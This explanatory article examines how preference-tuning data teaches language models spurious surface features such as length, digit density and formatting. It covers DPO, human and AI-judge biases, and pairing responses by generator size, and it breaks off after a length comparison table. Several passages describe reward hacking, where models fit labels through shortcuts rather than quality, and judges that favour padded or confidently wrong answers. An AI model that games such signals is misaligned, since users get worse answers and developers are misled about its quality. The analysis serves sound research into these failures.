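# Spurious surface features in preference pairs: how training learns them in place of quality

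## What is a preference pair, and when is a feature of it spurious?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By then, the model can already write fluent text and follow many instructions. Developers take a prompt, obtain two responses to it, and label the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair. Developers train the model on many thousands of these pairs to make responses like the chosen ones more likely.

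Developers want preference pairs to teach, for example, that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one, or that a helpful answer is better than an evasive one. This intended difference is the quality signal. But two responses to the same prompt almost never differ in quality alone. One may also be longer, use more bold type or contain more numerals. These properties are surface features, which a short program can measure without judging the content. When the better answers in a dataset also tend to contain more numerals, "prefer the better answer" and "prefer more numerals" both fit most of the labels, so training can reward numerals.

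### How people and programs make the pairs

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual reason for using comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one. In the classic arrangement, a paid annotator reads two responses side by side and picks one, often on a graded scale. Some scales have five points with a neutral middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and no middle, which forced a choice. Developers then usually discard the grades and keep only which response the annotator preferred.

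A cheaper way to build pairs is to score each response separately and then pair responses by score. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Human data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so many teams use a judge, a language model that decides which response is better. Human raters and judges both tend to favor certain lengths and layouts, so their labels reflect those features as well as quality.

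Some pairs can be labelled without anyone judging which response is better. In mathematics, a developer can pair a solution that reaches the right answer with one that does not. For instructions that a program can check, the developer can prompt a model once with the instruction and once without it, and mark the first response as chosen. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer shortcut that relies on the generators, the models that wrote the responses. The developer takes one response from a larger model and one from a smaller model of the same family, and always marks the larger model's response as chosen.

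However a pair is produced, "chosen" means better than the other response in the pair, and the label doesn't record why. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct. Both responses may be wrong, and a model can still learn from the less wrong one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, training needs a link between "A beat B" and some number attached to each response. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each response y gets a score r(y), and the probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores:

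P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 4 about 98%.

A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design, developers start from a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

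loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The quantity inside the parentheses is the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 1.31 for a margin of −1, where the rejected response scores higher. Once the reward model fits the pairs, developers use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the scores up while a penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

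A single score means nothing by itself, because adding 100 to every score leaves every margin, every probability and the loss unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as the two-stage method, namely high reward with a penalty for drift. That goal has a known best solution. If p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y, the best model multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this relation for the reward gives

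r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β × log Z

where p(y) is the probability under the best model and Z is the rescaling factor. Z would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss for one pair:

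loss = −log σ( β × log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − β × log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Each ratio measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The logarithm makes a doubling and a halving equal in size and opposite in sign. The log ratio times β is the response's implicit reward, which is used in place of the reward model's score. The difference between the two implicit rewards is again a reward margin, and the outer −log σ is the same loss as in the previous section.

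Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every ratio is 1, every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen response ten times as likely as it was and the rejected response a tenth as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% probability that the chosen response is preferred. Each training step is meant to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, but it does not always do both. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight.

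The loss constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a course based on his textbook that the chosen response can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster.

### Digit density, and why only differences count

Digit density is the number of digits in a response divided by its number of characters. *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction* (2023) includes it among its hand-crafted features of written responses, though not for preference training. Digit density is a convenient example because a program can measure it exactly and few people would consider it good in itself.

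Take the question "Which planet is the largest in the solar system?" and two answers:

- "Jupiter, some 11 times as wide as Earth."
- "Saturn, which spans 120,536 km in width."

Each answer has 40 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The first contains 2 digits, a density of 5%, and the second contains 6, a density of 15%. The second answer gives Saturn's diameter correctly, but Saturn is the wrong planet. A correctly labelled pair therefore has the Jupiter answer as chosen, even though the Saturn answer has the higher digit density.

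A crude reward model might give 2 points for a correct answer and add 30 times the digit density. Jupiter then scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and Saturn scores 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. The margin is −1, so under this model the right answer has only a 27% chance of being preferred. The differences alone give the same margin: 2 × (1 − 0) + 30 × (0.05 − 0.15) = −1. If both answers had a density of 15%, the digits would add 4.5 points to each and cancel out, leaving a margin of 2.

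Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that DPO has this form too when the model's preferences are a weighted sum of features. DPO is then a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numbers, which here are the feature differences between the chosen and the rejected response. In real neural networks, by contrast, a feature that both responses share can change how much another feature counts. But the loss still depends on each pair only through its margin, and anything that differs between the two responses can change that margin.

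If the chosen response has the higher digit density in eight pairs out of ten, a rule that always picks the response with the higher density gets 80% of the labels right while ignoring what the responses mean. Theory predicts that training will generally give such a feature some weight even when correctness is available as a signal.

### What makes a feature spurious

Correctness also predicts the label, so prediction alone cannot make a feature spurious. Moya and colleagues distinguish spurious features using an intervention that changes the feature while holding fixed everything that bears on the value of the response. If the preference should stay the same after this change, the feature is irrelevant to quality. It is spurious if it still predicts the labels in the training data.

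Digit density in the planet question meets the first condition. Writing "eleven" instead of "11" lowers the Jupiter answer's digit density from 5% to zero, but the answer makes the same claim and is still better than the Saturn answer.

The word "should" in this test refers to the preference that the task justifies, which may differ from the one a rater gives. Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same under the intervention, but they also acknowledge that spurious features can influence annotators. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives clear evidence of this influence, since response length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature in the analysis. Curci and colleagues explicitly divide features into those the developer wants the model to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and those to which it should stay indifferent,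 such as formatting and length. Statistics computed from the pairs can't determine which group a feature belongs to.

Work on reward models uses the same idea. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses the term "causal invariance" for the requirement that a score should not depend on attributes like length or style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes this requirement in its formula for the true reward by setting the coefficient of every term that contains a spurious attribute to zero.

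The intervention can be hard to carry out. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of shortening a response from length 100 to length 50, which is very hard to do without changing anything else. Digits can be removed by spelling out numbers, but this makes the text longer. "120,536" takes 7 characters, while "one hundred and twenty thousand, five hundred and thirty-six" takes 60. In the Saturn answer, digit density would drop to zero, but length would grow from 40 characters to 93, so a change in the score could come from either.

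Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. In a summary of a company's quarterly results, digit density is partly a measure of quality. Readers want figures for revenue, costs and profit more than a phrase like "solid growth", and they can find "4.2 million" faster than the same amount in words. But in a condolence letter, "I worked with her for 14 years" offers no more comfort than "I worked with her for fourteen years". A model that learned to favour digits from financial summaries and also favoured them in letters would be acting on a spurious feature, even though digits were partly a sign of quality in the summaries.

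A prompt can even make a surface feature the only thing that determines which response is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, uses the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The chosen response has no capital letters and the rejected one has ordinary capitals, so capitalization correctly decides the preference. This example limits an argument that Curci and colleagues make about formatting marks in mathematics answers. They argue that if the task truly requires a mark, it should appear in both responses and so cannot distinguish them. That holds when both generators follow the instruction, but if one ignores it, the mark distinguishes the responses for a good reason, which readers can recognize only by checking the prompt.

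### Why label errors are a different problem

Annotators make mistakes, and two raters often disagree, but spurious features behave quite differently from these random errors. Feature accuracy is how often one feature alone picks out the preferred response, with ties broken by a coin toss. A feature with 50% accuracy carries no information about which response is preferred.

If a feature has accuracy a when every label is right, and annotators then flip a random fraction e of the labels, its new accuracy is a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e. An uninformative feature, with a at 50%, stays at 50% whatever the error rate. A 20% error rate lowers a feature's accuracy from 90% to 74%. Random errors weaken existing signals and favour no feature over another. In a small dataset, an uninformative feature can still look predictive by chance. Its accuracy will typically be about five percentage points away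 from 50% among 100 pairs, but only half a point away among 10,000.

A systematic difference does not shrink as more pairs are added. If the chosen response has more digits in 80% of pairs because of how the developer built the dataset, then in ten times as many pairs built the same way, the figure will still be about 80%, only estimated more precisely. Curci and colleagues draw this contrast for the shortcut of having a larger model write every chosen response. Earlier work had treated the noise in such data as occasional errors of correctness, whereas a habit that distinguishes the larger model from the one writing the rejected responses recurs throughout the dataset.

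Wrong labels are a separate problem. A faulty answer key might mark the Saturn answer as chosen, and anyone who checks the facts can find and reverse the mistake. The two problems can overlap, since a rater who picks the answer with more numbers whenever in doubt will produce both wrong labels and a spurious feature. But a feature can be spurious even when every label is right. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 factual questions, each with the correct answer marked as chosen, where the correct answer happens to have the higher digit density in 800 cases. Digit density would then be a spurious feature, although a fact-checker would find no labels to correct.

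Moya and colleagues stress in a plain-language post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, that the problem arises even with unlimited data and no wrong preferences. In their test case, a choice between two hotels, features that matter, such as the hotel's rating, are correlated in the training pairs with features that don't, such as its street number. Even if every label marks the better hotel, a model can learn to rely partly on street number. It will still choose well until it has to choose in a city where the good hotels have different street numbers.

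## How do human raters and AI judges put surface preferences into the labels?

A surface feature can enter the labels when raters prefer responses that have it. They may like the feature itself or something that tends to come with it, such as the extra detail in a longer answer. To estimate how much a feature matters, researchers need people who have each rated several responses to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts and between people don't affect the estimate.

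### What human raters reward

Participants in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, first stated how important they found attributes such as factuality, helpfulness and safety. They then held about six conversations each with language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analyses 29,347 of these scores, from 1,396 people and 21 models. It compares only responses to the same message and adjusts for which model wrote each response and where it appeared in the display.

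The survey had no question about length, but a response that was longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same message, scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, in lists and headings with 1.93 more, and in refusal phrases with 2.14 fewer. The median gap between the best and worst scores in a conversation was 52 points, so length can change which response wins when the scores are close, but seldom otherwise. Model identity and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve measured features raised this to 25.6%.

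Longer answers might also score well because better models write more. The adjustment for each model's average score partly addresses this. Later turns in the conversations allow a stricter check, because participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still scored higher in those turns, but the effect was only 1.84 points.

One of the twelve features, the count of numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, is similar to digit density. The researchers meant it as a proxy for factual and informative content. With the other features held fixed, it had almost no association with how factual and informative people found a response (0.01 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.09 for length). These participants seem to have judged informativeness more by how much a response contained than by how densely it used numbers and names.

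Expertise does not remove the preference for length. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 choices between medical answers, made by more than 736 clinicians who did not know which model had written each answer. The answers the clinicians chose were systematically longer than the ones they rejected.

Elhassan and colleagues had enough data on 5,168 of these comparisons to test which differences best predicted the choice. They fitted separate regressions and measured each one's fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts nothing and approaches 1 for perfect prediction. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness together, 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, and 0.0002 for refusals and advice to seek further care.

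Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness the "surface signal", but only length is a surface feature in the sense used here. Clarity and completeness are clinicians' judgments of content, and a complete answer is usually a better one. The three predictors also overlap heavily with accuracy and harmlessness. The fit with all five was 0.731, about 0.18 higher than with accuracy and harmlessness alone. The result doesn't show that clinicians chose by appearance as much as by safety.

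Clinicians rarely preferred an answer they had graded as less accurate (2.1% of choices) or more harmful (4.0%). But they gave both answers the same grade for accuracy in 37% of comparisons, and the same grade for harmlessness in 42%. Something else had to decide those choices, so the labels also reflect whatever that was.

### How much the datasets vary

In some datasets the preference for length is barely visible. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The chosen response was longer by an average of only 16 characters, or about three words, and in most pairs the difference was close to zero. Even so, giving their best reward model the length as an extra input raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score raised it to 78%.

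A dataset with a weak length effect can still contain other strong preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for them without deciding in advance what to measure. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here learns a short list of recurring differences between paired responses. A language model then described each difference, and a regression estimated how much it changed a response's chance of winning when both responses had the same number of words.

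In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. In LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two responses, responses with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, the win rate was 48 points lower for responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so these figures describe open-ended conversations. The figures are also associations, and a response with headings may be better organized in ways that the length control does not capture. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the preference.

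Raters can favor a feature in one dataset and penalize it in another. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Preferences also differ among annotators within a dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although annotators there strongly prefer lists on average. Developers who mix datasets may therefore end up with surface preferences that partly cancel out or that are determined by the largest dataset.

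Community Alignment also contains a real case where sensible choices produced a spurious feature. Responses that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators were right to prefer the other response, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

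The way developers obtain the responses also limits which preferences a dataset can record. For Community Alignment, developers prompted one model to give four answers with diverse values, and the answers differed mostly in topic. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models and differed more in style, tone and willingness to answer.

### What AI judges reward

Researchers can test AI judges more directly than they can test human raters, by changing a response and asking the judge again. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, did this for twelve possible biases with a test called JudgeBiasBench. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs with human labels and introduced one irrelevant attribute, such as attractive formatting, a confident tone or an invented citation. They then had a separate strong model check the altered pairs, and discarded those in which the change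 had reversed which response was really better.

To separate bias from ignorance, Zhou and colleagues measure only pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error of knowledge, and it might just as readily reject the same answer in bold type. They tested 18 judges, 11 that write out a verdict and 7 that only output a score. Both kinds showed clear biases, though individual judges differed a great deal in which ones. Trained reward models are of the second kind, and *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also describes them as prone to favour length, formatting and confidence.

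Concreteness bias, one of the twelve biases, is close to the running example. Zhou and colleagues define it as a preference for specific details, including numerical values and complex terminology. In their illustration, two responses compare 0.11 with 0.9. The correct response says that 0.9 is greater. The wrong one writes the numbers as 0.110 and 0.90 and says that the first exceeds the second by 0.20. Digit density, by character count, is 13% in the correct response and 23% in the wrong one. A judge swayed by the extra digits would mark the wrong response as chosen, and the label would favor higher digit density.

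The category also covers technical terms, and adding details usually makes a response longer, so this is not a measurement of digit density. The model that screens the altered pairs is itself a language model, and if it shares a bias with the judges, it may miss some pairs in which quality changed.

AI judges may also react to confidence differently from people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues found that judges penalize expressions of uncertainty while humans do not. The 14-point loss in HH-RLHF, where the annotators were human, seems to conflict with this, but the feature Movva and colleagues found there combines uncertainty with deflecting the question. The annotators may have objected mainly to not getting an answer.

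AI judges can also be far more uniform in their preferences than human raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the two on 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained for extended reasoning and one from a model without that training. Seven human readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. A group of AI judge configurations, which the researchers had selected for their agreement with human ratings of earlier stories, preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs.

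Individual readers can be compared directly with the judge because each gave one verdict per pair, which avoids comparing a share of votes with a share of pairs. They preferred the reasoning models in 37% to 80% of pairs, so even the reader who favoured those models most did so much less often than the judge. The judge's preference partly tracked sentence length.

That uniformity matters for training because it can make a surface rule look almost perfect, whereas disagreement among human readers keeps the rule from looking very useful. Suppose the stories from the reasoning models always had shorter sentences. A rule that picks the story with shorter sentences would agree with 55% of the human votes and 98% of the judge's labels. It is unclear how far this applies to factual answers, because readers of fiction disagree unusually often.

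### Is the preference for length a bias?

Zhou and colleagues treat length as a bias, which they define as favouring longer responses even when their quality is comparable or lower. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is only the visible part of something that raters have good reason to want. They split the perceived quality of a response into two parts:

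perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whatever makes a response acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and free of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which Hu and colleagues measure by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much content the response adds given the prompt. On this account, longer responses win because they usually contain more information.

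The two accounts make different predictions. If raters reward length itself, padding should help about equally on every question. If they reward information, padding should not help but real detail should, and its advantage should be larger on questions where there is more to say.

Hu and colleagues tested how GPT-4 judges padded answers, using the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a common test of chatbots. When they repeated GPT-4's ordinary answer three times, the result beat the single copy less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated material also lost clearly. But when they asked GPT-4 for comprehensive answers, these beat the ordinary ones in 65.8% of comparisons, while brief answers won only 16.0%. A panel of 25 people who work with language models gave similar results, with win rates of 61.6% for the comprehensive answers and 10.8% for the brief ones.

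These results rule out the idea that the longer response always wins, but not that length earns a smaller bonus. An answer that repeats itself three times is easy to notice, and the penalty for repetition could easily hide a bonus for length. Subtler padding, such as restating a point in new words, would be a better test.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and had it judge them against its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

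| Average length | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The drop in the last row contradicts a fixed reward for every extra word. Information mass doesn't explain the drop either, since the longest answers had the highest measured entropy. Hu and colleagues attribute it to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency. They may well be right, but their explanation is hard to refute unless someone measures desirability separately, because a fall in desirability could offset any rise in information.

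The human ratings in PRISM fit the prediction that the effect of length depends on the question. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that the effect grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length and was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. Longer prompts and disputed subjects usually call for fuller answers. The median response in PRISM was also only 57 words long, and another sentence often adds something useful to an answer that short. A preference for 80 words over 50 is therefore weak evidence about whether people would prefer a 700-word answer that is padded.

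In the medical data, by contrast, longer responses failed on accuracy more often, although they tended to win. Elhassan and colleagues found accuracy failures in 50% of ratings of longer responses and 24% of ratings of shorter ones. Harder cases may explain part of the gap, since they invite both longer answers and more mistakes. Accuracy failures also rose with the length of the case description, from 24% to 39%.

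Hu and colleagues also argue that correcting for length removes something people value. AlpacaEval has a version of its score that statistically removes the effect of length. For the brief answers, this correction raised the win rate under the GPT-4 judge from 16.0% to 35.2%, while the human panel gave them only 10.8%. The argument works if the human panel is the right standard. But if people share the judge's bias toward long answers, the judge's agreement with them can't show that the bias is harmless.

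Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference of similar length. The human win rate was then 56.0% for detailed answers and 29.6% for brief ones, so the gap between them shrank from 51 percentage points to 26. A shorter reference also contains less information, so matching lengths removes some of the detailed answers' legitimate advantage together with any bias. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that length accounted for half of the original preference. The references also matched the answers' lengths only to within ranges of 200 words, so some difference in length could remain.

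For some users, brevity is part of quality. PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later scores. The effect of length varied widely between people. If it follows a bell curve, about one in eleven would favour the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. A single label doesn't show whether the annotator wanted more information, wanted less to read or failed to notice the padding.

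Much of the preference for length looks like a preference for information, but irrelevant attributes still sway judges in tests that try to hold quality fixed. How much each contributes is unsettled. The distinction matters less for training, because a model could fit many of the labels by counting words even if every annotator rewarded only information. Hu and colleagues found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 widely used preference datasets, and they call length a spurious correlation that reward models learn from annotators' liking for detail.

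## What happens when preferred and rejected responses come from two different models?

Developers can keep raters' tastes out of the labels by not using raters. In the shortcut mentioned earlier, a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote the response. Labelling is then free, but any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label, whether or not it relates to quality.

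### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the case for the shortcut in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even if it can already write something as good as either. According to the hypothesis, preference training on some pairs makes the model write better than the chosen response, even though imitating that response would not help the model and might harm it. The difference gives the model a direction to improve in, and it can go further in that direction than either response does.

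In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, lowered the average to 4.4 when those responses had three headings each. But DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. Headings are also a surface feature, and DPO amplified a difference of one heading far beyond anything in the data.

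Geng and colleagues based their main test on Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe in which GPT-4o scores responses from many strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses, using Qwen 2.5 3B (3 billion parameters) to write the chosen ones and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write the rejected ones. They trained an 8B model on these cheap pairs and compared it with the official Tülu 3 model, which its developers had trained from the same starting point on the original data. Over 11 benchmarks, the starting model averaged 57.2, the model trained on the Qwen pairs 63.4, and the official model 63.0.

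The larger model does not always write the better response. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same pairs, it agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks such labels against known answers. These answers identify the better response in only about a fifth of the pairs, and in the rest, usually both responses are wrong. In that fifth, the size-based label was right for 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs from agentic tasks, but only about 66% to 67% from reasoning tasks.

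Training on the difference between two models' responses does not always help. Pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 72B with those from the 32B or 14B model in the same family made the trained model worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that another same-family pair, from models called ZeroSearch, failed to improve a stronger student model.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. In this setting, each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. If c and r are the directions of the stronger and the weaker teacher, the average training step moves the student along c − r. The subtraction cancels whatever the teachers have in common but leaves a part unrelated to the true direction. In many dimensions, this part is usually almost at right angles to the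 student's own errors, so at first it does little harm. If training goes on too long, the student picks up the teachers' errors. The theorem holds for most pairs of teachers drawn at random with given accuracies, but not necessarily for any particular pair.

The Allen Institute for AI used this method to train Olmo 3, a family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For the version that reasons at length before answering, imitating the 32B model's responses made the model worse, but pairing those responses with much weaker ones still gave a useful signal. The institute did not use a judge for this version because there were too few open reasoning models to make up a varied pool. For the ordinary chat version, it added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. It also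 took steps to reduce length bias in the preference data.

It is less clear what a model learns from such pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model on mathematics problems. The rejected responses always came from a 3B model, while the chosen ones came from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose. A judge's ratings suggest that the reasoning in the chosen responses also improved. For example, their lead over the rejected responses on whether each step followed from the one before grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale.

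In another test, Lee and colleagues took all responses from a single 4B model and varied whether the chosen and rejected answers were correct. Training on pairs with a correct answer chosen over an incorrect one raised the mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Pairs with an incorrect answer chosen over a correct one also raised it, and all four combinations ended between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible, but none of their five quality ratings covers formatting, so surface features could also contribute.

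### How a fixed pair makes a feature predictive

Language models have recognizable habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell with very high accuracy which model had written a text. For chat models, even the first few words helped identify the model. When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, recognizing which model wrote each response is enough to get every label right.

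Curci and colleagues worked out how much a single habit reveals. They treat a feature as either present or absent, so for digit density, a response might count as "high" if more than 5% of its characters are digits. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's responses that have the feature and p_r the share of the smaller model's. A rule that always picks the response with the feature is right when only the chosen response has it and wrong when only the rejected one does. When both or neither have it, the rule has to guess:

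feature accuracy = P(only chosen) + ½ × P(both or neither)

If the two models write independently, the first probability is p_c(1 − p_r), and the second is p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r). Putting these in and simplifying gives ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the smaller model shows the feature more often, the opposite rule works better, so the general result uses the size of the gap:

feature accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

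Suppose the larger model's responses have high digit density 70% of the time and the smaller model's 30% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, 49 (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) have high density only in the chosen response, and 9 (0.3 × 0.3 × 100) only in the rejected one. The other 42 are ties, and guessing gets 21 of them right. The rule is therefore right in 49 + 21 = 70 pairs, or 70%, which matches the formula.

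Assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent simplifies the calculation, but it isn't necessary. A question about percentages will draw digits from both models, so both responses tend to have a high density of digits. This correlation changes the number of ties, but the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected one does, is always p_c − p_r, the difference between the feature's rates in chosen and rejected responses.

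A feature can look harmless across a whole dataset and still be a strong predictor for each type of prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for mathematics and half for essays, and the larger model uses more digits in mathematics but fewer in essays:

| Prompts | Larger model, high density | Smaller model, high density | Gap | Feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 20% | +0.6 | 80% |
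| Essays | 20% | 80% | −0.6 | 80% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Over the full dataset, the two models use high digit density equally often, so this feature alone doesn't predict which response is preferred. But the rule "prefer digits in mathematics and avoid them in essays" predicts 80% of all labels correctly. A language model's input includes the prompt before the response, so the model can learn this rule as easily as a simpler one.

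### When a pool of generators removes the bias

With many generators, the gap varies from pair to pair, and what counts is its average:

feature accuracy = ½ + ½ |average gap|

Suppose 70% of model A's responses and 30% of model B's have high digit density. If each model wrote the chosen response in half of the pairs, the gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 would cancel, and feature accuracy would be 50%. If A wrote the chosen response in three quarters of the pairs, the average gap would be 0.2 and feature accuracy would be 60%.

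Curci and colleagues show that the bias disappears if selection depends only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. Real pools can violate both conditions. Judges have their own surface preferences, as the previous section described. Stronger models may also write longer answers or use more numerals, in which case the feature remains predictive however many generators the developer adds. The gaps must also cancel within each type of prompt. A pool in which A writes most of the chosen mathematics answers and B writes most of the chosen essays would recreate the problem in the table above.

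### Fixed pairs compared with judged data

Curci and colleagues tested the effect on olmo2-1b-prefmix, a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a judge. They kept the prompts, had fixed pairs of models write new responses, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They trained six chat models of 1.5B to 8B parameters on each version and measured the change on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science questions, truthfulness and instruction following.

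Training on the judged data raised each of the six models' average scores, by 0.52 to 3.83 percentage points. Training on pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B raised three of the models' scores by 0.15 to 1.64 points and lowered the other three by 0.71 to 2.99. Curci and colleagues also tried four more generator pairs on four of the trained models. Fixed generator pairs usually did much worse than the judged data, but for Mistral 7B, which gained only 0.52 points from the judged data, two of the five generator pairs did at least as well.

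A mismatch between the prompts and the trained models does not seem to be the reason. OLMo 2 1B, the model the dataset was originally built for, gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks from the judged data but lost 0.14 points on average with fixed pairs.

The training statistics are the main evidence that the models learned something other than quality. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model in training gives the chosen response the higher implicit reward. It was about 27% higher on the fixed pairs than on the other kind of data, but the models trained on the fixed pairs improved less on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking.

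They reason that the prompts and the difference in quality were the same in both settings, so the extra accuracy must come from patterns specific to the generators. But the responses were new, and nothing ensured that the difference in quality stayed the same. If Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B by a wider and more consistent margin than the judged winners beat the losers, its pairs would be easier to rank on quality alone. Higher reward accuracy combined with lower benchmark gains suggests a shortcut without showing which one.

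Length is the most obvious candidate. The table shows how often the chosen response was longer in each dataset and the average benchmark change across the four models that were trained on every dataset.

| Dataset | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters | Average benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged data | 55% | 64 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 |
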